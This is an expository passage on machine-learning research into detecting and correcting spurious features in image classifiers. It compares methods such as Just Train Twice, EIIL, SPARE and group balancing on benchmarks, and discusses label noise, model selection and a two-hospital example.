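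A later version of the paper by Joshi, Xue and colleagues, retitled *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), tests the same premise on more realistic images. In its SpuCoSun dataset, the label is one of four kinds of scene and the spurious feature is an object added by an image generator. For example, 98.5% of recreational scenes contain sports equipment. In the fast version of the dataset, the equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can also be a basketball or a tennis ball, so the network takes longer to learn it, though still less time than it takes to learn the scene.

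The table gives worst-group accuracy. *Group balancing* uses the true group labels to fill every batch with equal numbers from each group.

| Method | Fast spurious feature | Slow spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow feature did less harm in ordinary training but was harder to correct without group labels. All three inference methods came within a point of group balancing or beat it when the feature was fast, but trailed it by 4 to 14 points when the feature was slow. EIIL's own score hardly changed, so the problem does not affect every method equally. Joshi and colleagues also checked the inferred groups and found that more minority examples ended up in majority groups when the feature was slow. They attribute this to the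 network using some of the core feature early in training.

However, researchers can exaggerate the detection model's bias instead of waiting for a natural early phase. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) lists several ways to do this: a loss that favours easy examples, training settings chosen to increase the bias, or a network too small to learn the core feature. These methods could widen a small difference in difficulty between the core and spurious features. They help less when the two are about equally hard to learn, and a network too small to learn the core feature may also be too small to learn the spurious one.

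### Perfect correlation

In MNIST-CIFAR, every 0 is above an automobile and every 1 is above a truck. An early error set from this data contains images that the network has not learned yet, but the digit matches the label in all of them. Giving some images more weight leaves the correlation between digit and label at 100%, so group inference cannot help.

A plot of prediction depth can still reveal a problem when the correlation is perfect, because it needs no minority examples. The joined images that Murali and colleagues used were perfectly correlated, and in their X-ray data, the mean depth was lowest when every diseased patient had a chest drain. The premise about minority examples is therefore necessary for finding and reweighting them, but not for noticing that a network solves a hard task with suspiciously easy features.

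When the spurious feature always matches the label, correcting the network requires a different approach. Qiu and colleagues point to research that tries to learn diverse features in this case by training several models that all fit the training data but rely on different features. A simple example is the second network that Morwani and colleagues trained after removing the directions used by the first.

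Labelled images from deployment can show which of these models to keep, if the features predict different labels there. The training data cannot, because every model labels all of it correctly. Suppose one model uses the digit, another uses the photograph, and they disagree about a new image of a 0 above a truck. In a two-class task, exactly one of them is right, so the correct label is evidence for one model over the other. If the photograph model is right on 90% of the images where they disagree, then labelling three of those images and choosing the model that gets more of them right will select the photograph model 97% of the time.

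So a few labels can be enough once a suitable pair of models exists. Getting that pair is harder, because an ordinary photograph contains many features, and several models can differ while all relying on parts of the background.

### Other reasons for an early error

Even when a dataset contains minority examples, a network also gets other examples wrong early in training. Bell and Sagun combined two pairs of CIFAR-100 classes into a two-class task. One group contained flowers and aquatic mammals, and the other contained medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The groups were the same size and had the same mix of labels, so group membership carried no information about the label.

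Training accuracy nevertheless rose much faster for the flowers and aquatic mammals. The gap in test accuracy between the groups peaked after a few steps, declined slightly and then persisted, even though both groups eventually reached perfect training accuracy. This gap was also larger than the gap between two networks each trained on only one of the groups. Bell and Sagun also found larger gaps than expected in two practical tasks with balanced data: estimating age from faces, where they compared racial groups, and recognising household objects, where they compared income groups.

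An early error set from the combined task would probably consist mostly of mammals and carnivores. It would look like a minority that breaks a correlation, although the researchers put no such correlation in the data. Giving these images extra weight might still help, as duplicating the harder images in CIFAR-10 did for Nguyen and colleagues, but the benefit would come from finding difficult examples rather than a spurious feature.

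Mislabelled examples are a more serious problem. In a dataset with two equally common classes and a correlation strength of 95%, a network that reads only the background gets the minority images wrong, but it also gets mislabelled majority images wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, half of its errors are correctly labelled minority images and half are mislabelled majority images.

Joshi and colleagues tested much smaller amounts of label noise on their coloured digits, using an easily learned colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

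| Wrong labels | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| 0.01% | 69.7% | 70.3% | 71.7% |
| 0.1% | 64.4% | 56.9% | 64.2% |

Only 0.5% of the images in this dataset belong to minority groups, so a noise level of 0.1% adds about one mislabelled image for every five minority images. Just Train Twice lost 12 points at that level. (The drop at 0.01% is about as large as its variation between runs.)

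Group balancing lost almost 13 points, even though it used group labels, and group DRO lost 18. Joshi and colleagues describe group balancing as more robust to label noise, but these figures do not support that. The losses are probably similar because a mislabelled image is in the minority by definition. If someone labels an image from the red class green, its red patch does not match its label, so even a method that knew the colour of every patch would place it in a minority group of the green class. The damage therefore comes from giving rare examples extra weight, and better group inference would not prevent it.

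When the researchers corrupted the core feature, the digits themselves, at a noise level of 20%, Just Train Twice fell from 76.4% to 69.0%, while group balancing stayed at about 78%. The group labels did help here, probably because a damaged digit can cause an early error even when its colour is typical.

An attacker can also plant corrupted examples in the training data. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that Just Train Twice gives these examples extra weight, even while it improves worst-group accuracy.

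Comparing two models, as Learning from Failure does, can filter out some of these cases, but it works for a mislabelled image only while the final model has not memorised it.

### Choosing when to look

Detection methods have settings, including the epoch at which to look, and most published results come from settings that researchers chose with group labels. Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to measure how much the settings matter. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the three with the best worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data, and repeated each of these combinations three times. Within the recommended ranges, the worst combinations reached at most 30% of the best combinations' worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, where *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that correcting one shortcut strengthened others, careful tuning alone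 improved the results by 23% on average.

Average validation accuracy is a poor substitute when the validation data have the same skew as the training data. Suppose one model gets 98% of majority images and 60% of minority images right, while another gets 93% and 90%. With a correlation strength of 95%, their average accuracies are 96.1% and 92.9%, so someone choosing by the average would keep the model that relies more on the background.

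*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tests Just Train Twice on datasets of digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. When the researchers chose settings using validation data with group labels, the method mostly performed about as well as the others in the comparison. When they chose settings by overall accuracy, it did better than ordinary training only on the digits.

Several newer methods try to avoid using group labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) splits the validation data into inferred environments with different correlations, then uses these instead of true groups to choose a model. It retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples, and claims near-optimal worst-group accuracy. However, the model selection won't account for the spurious feature if the inferred environments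 don't capture it.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates the danger. It compares ways of finding and correcting spurious features when data are scarce. On the Follicles dataset, validation scores did not reliably predict test scores even with true labels for the spurious feature, although the best model in validation was also the best in the test. When the researchers replaced the true labels with ones inferred by the SpRAy method, choosing a model by validation score was little better than choosing at random.

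POTER, which weights training examples to match a small reference set, gives more encouraging results. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, a 2026 paper on the method, reports 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with only about 60 reference images. POTER can also perform well without group labels if the validation images are representative of the test images.

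That condition leaves out some of the work involved. On Waterbirds, the validation images show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. In the earlier example, the two models would average 79% and 91.5% on balanced data, so choosing by average accuracy would give the right one. Nobody has to label the backgrounds, but someone has to collect images in which the correlation is absent, which usually requires knowing about the correlation first.

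Even with labelled validation data, the methods perform much worse on harder benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals from ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Landbirds usually appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,000 majority images and 500 minority images. In the first version of the paper, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, while in the later version they used a larger ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

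| Method | ResNet-18, random weights | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 11.8% | 57.4% |
| EIIL | 12.9% | 64.9% |
| SPARE | 31.2% | 61.6% |
| Group balancing | 41.1% | 69.9% |

From random weights, Just Train Twice and EIIL were barely better than ordinary training. All the methods did far better with the pretrained network, and EIIL overtook SPARE. The two columns differ in network size as well as pretraining, so we can't separate the two effects. On Waterbirds, even group balancing reached only 50.6% from random weights, so high scores on that benchmark depend heavily on what a network learned about birds during pretraining.

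The change in ranking is part of a wider pattern. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks don't meaningfully measure a method's performance. They advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem. This is sensible when the spurious correlation is known, but difficult when nobody has found it yet.

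### One training set, two uses

Suppose two hospitals receive the same set of chest X-rays, labelled for collapsed lung, in which most of the diseased patients already have a chest drain. The first wants to find new patients who need treatment. The drain is a spurious feature for this purpose because untreated patients do not have one. The second wants to sort an archive of X-rays in which drains are just as common among diseased patients as in the training set. The drain is a reliable sign of disease in that archive, and a network that ignored it would make more mistakes.

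If both hospitals train the same network from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, their networks will be identical after every step, and so will the early errors, the clusters of outputs and the prediction depths. A detection method that uses only this information must give both hospitals the same answer about the drain, which will be wrong for one of them. Randomizing the method does not help. If it flags the drain with probability *p*, it is right for the first hospital with probability *p* and for the second with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 50%.

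Murali and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if it is correlated with the label in the training distribution but not in the test distribution. Training uses no examples from the test distribution, so observing it can show that a feature is easy to learn but not that it is spurious. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a correlated feature can be benign and informative, in which case it may be best for a network to learn both features.

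The example of the two hospitals shows that early learning can't prove a feature is spurious, but it could still be evidence. If most features that networks learn unexpectedly early turn out to be unreliable, an early feature deserves suspicion even before anyone knows how the network will be used. Murali and colleagues mention earlier work based on a "too-good-to-be-true" prior, which holds that simple solutions are unlikely to be valid across contexts. The strength of this evidence depends on how often early features are spurious, which will differ between easy tasks such as reading digits and hard ones such as diagnosis.

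A more modest defence is that early detection narrows down what a person has to check. Murali and colleagues claim only that an early peak in prediction depth should raise suspicion. When Yang and colleagues searched Restricted ImageNet, they split the nine classes into 18 clusters. Someone could look at 20 images from each cluster, 360 in all, and notice the insects on green leaves after seeing only a tiny part of the training set.

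Once someone has identified a candidate feature, testing it takes little work. Suppose the presence of a drain matches the label in 95% of the training images, and a doctor labels 50 X-rays from the hospital where the network will be used, half of them from diseased patients. The presence of a drain should match the diagnosis in about 47 or 48 of them if the correlation holds there, but in only about 25, give or take three or four, if drains are unrelated to the diagnosis. Fifty X-rays are enough to distinguish these two cases, but the test only covers features that someone has already thought to check.
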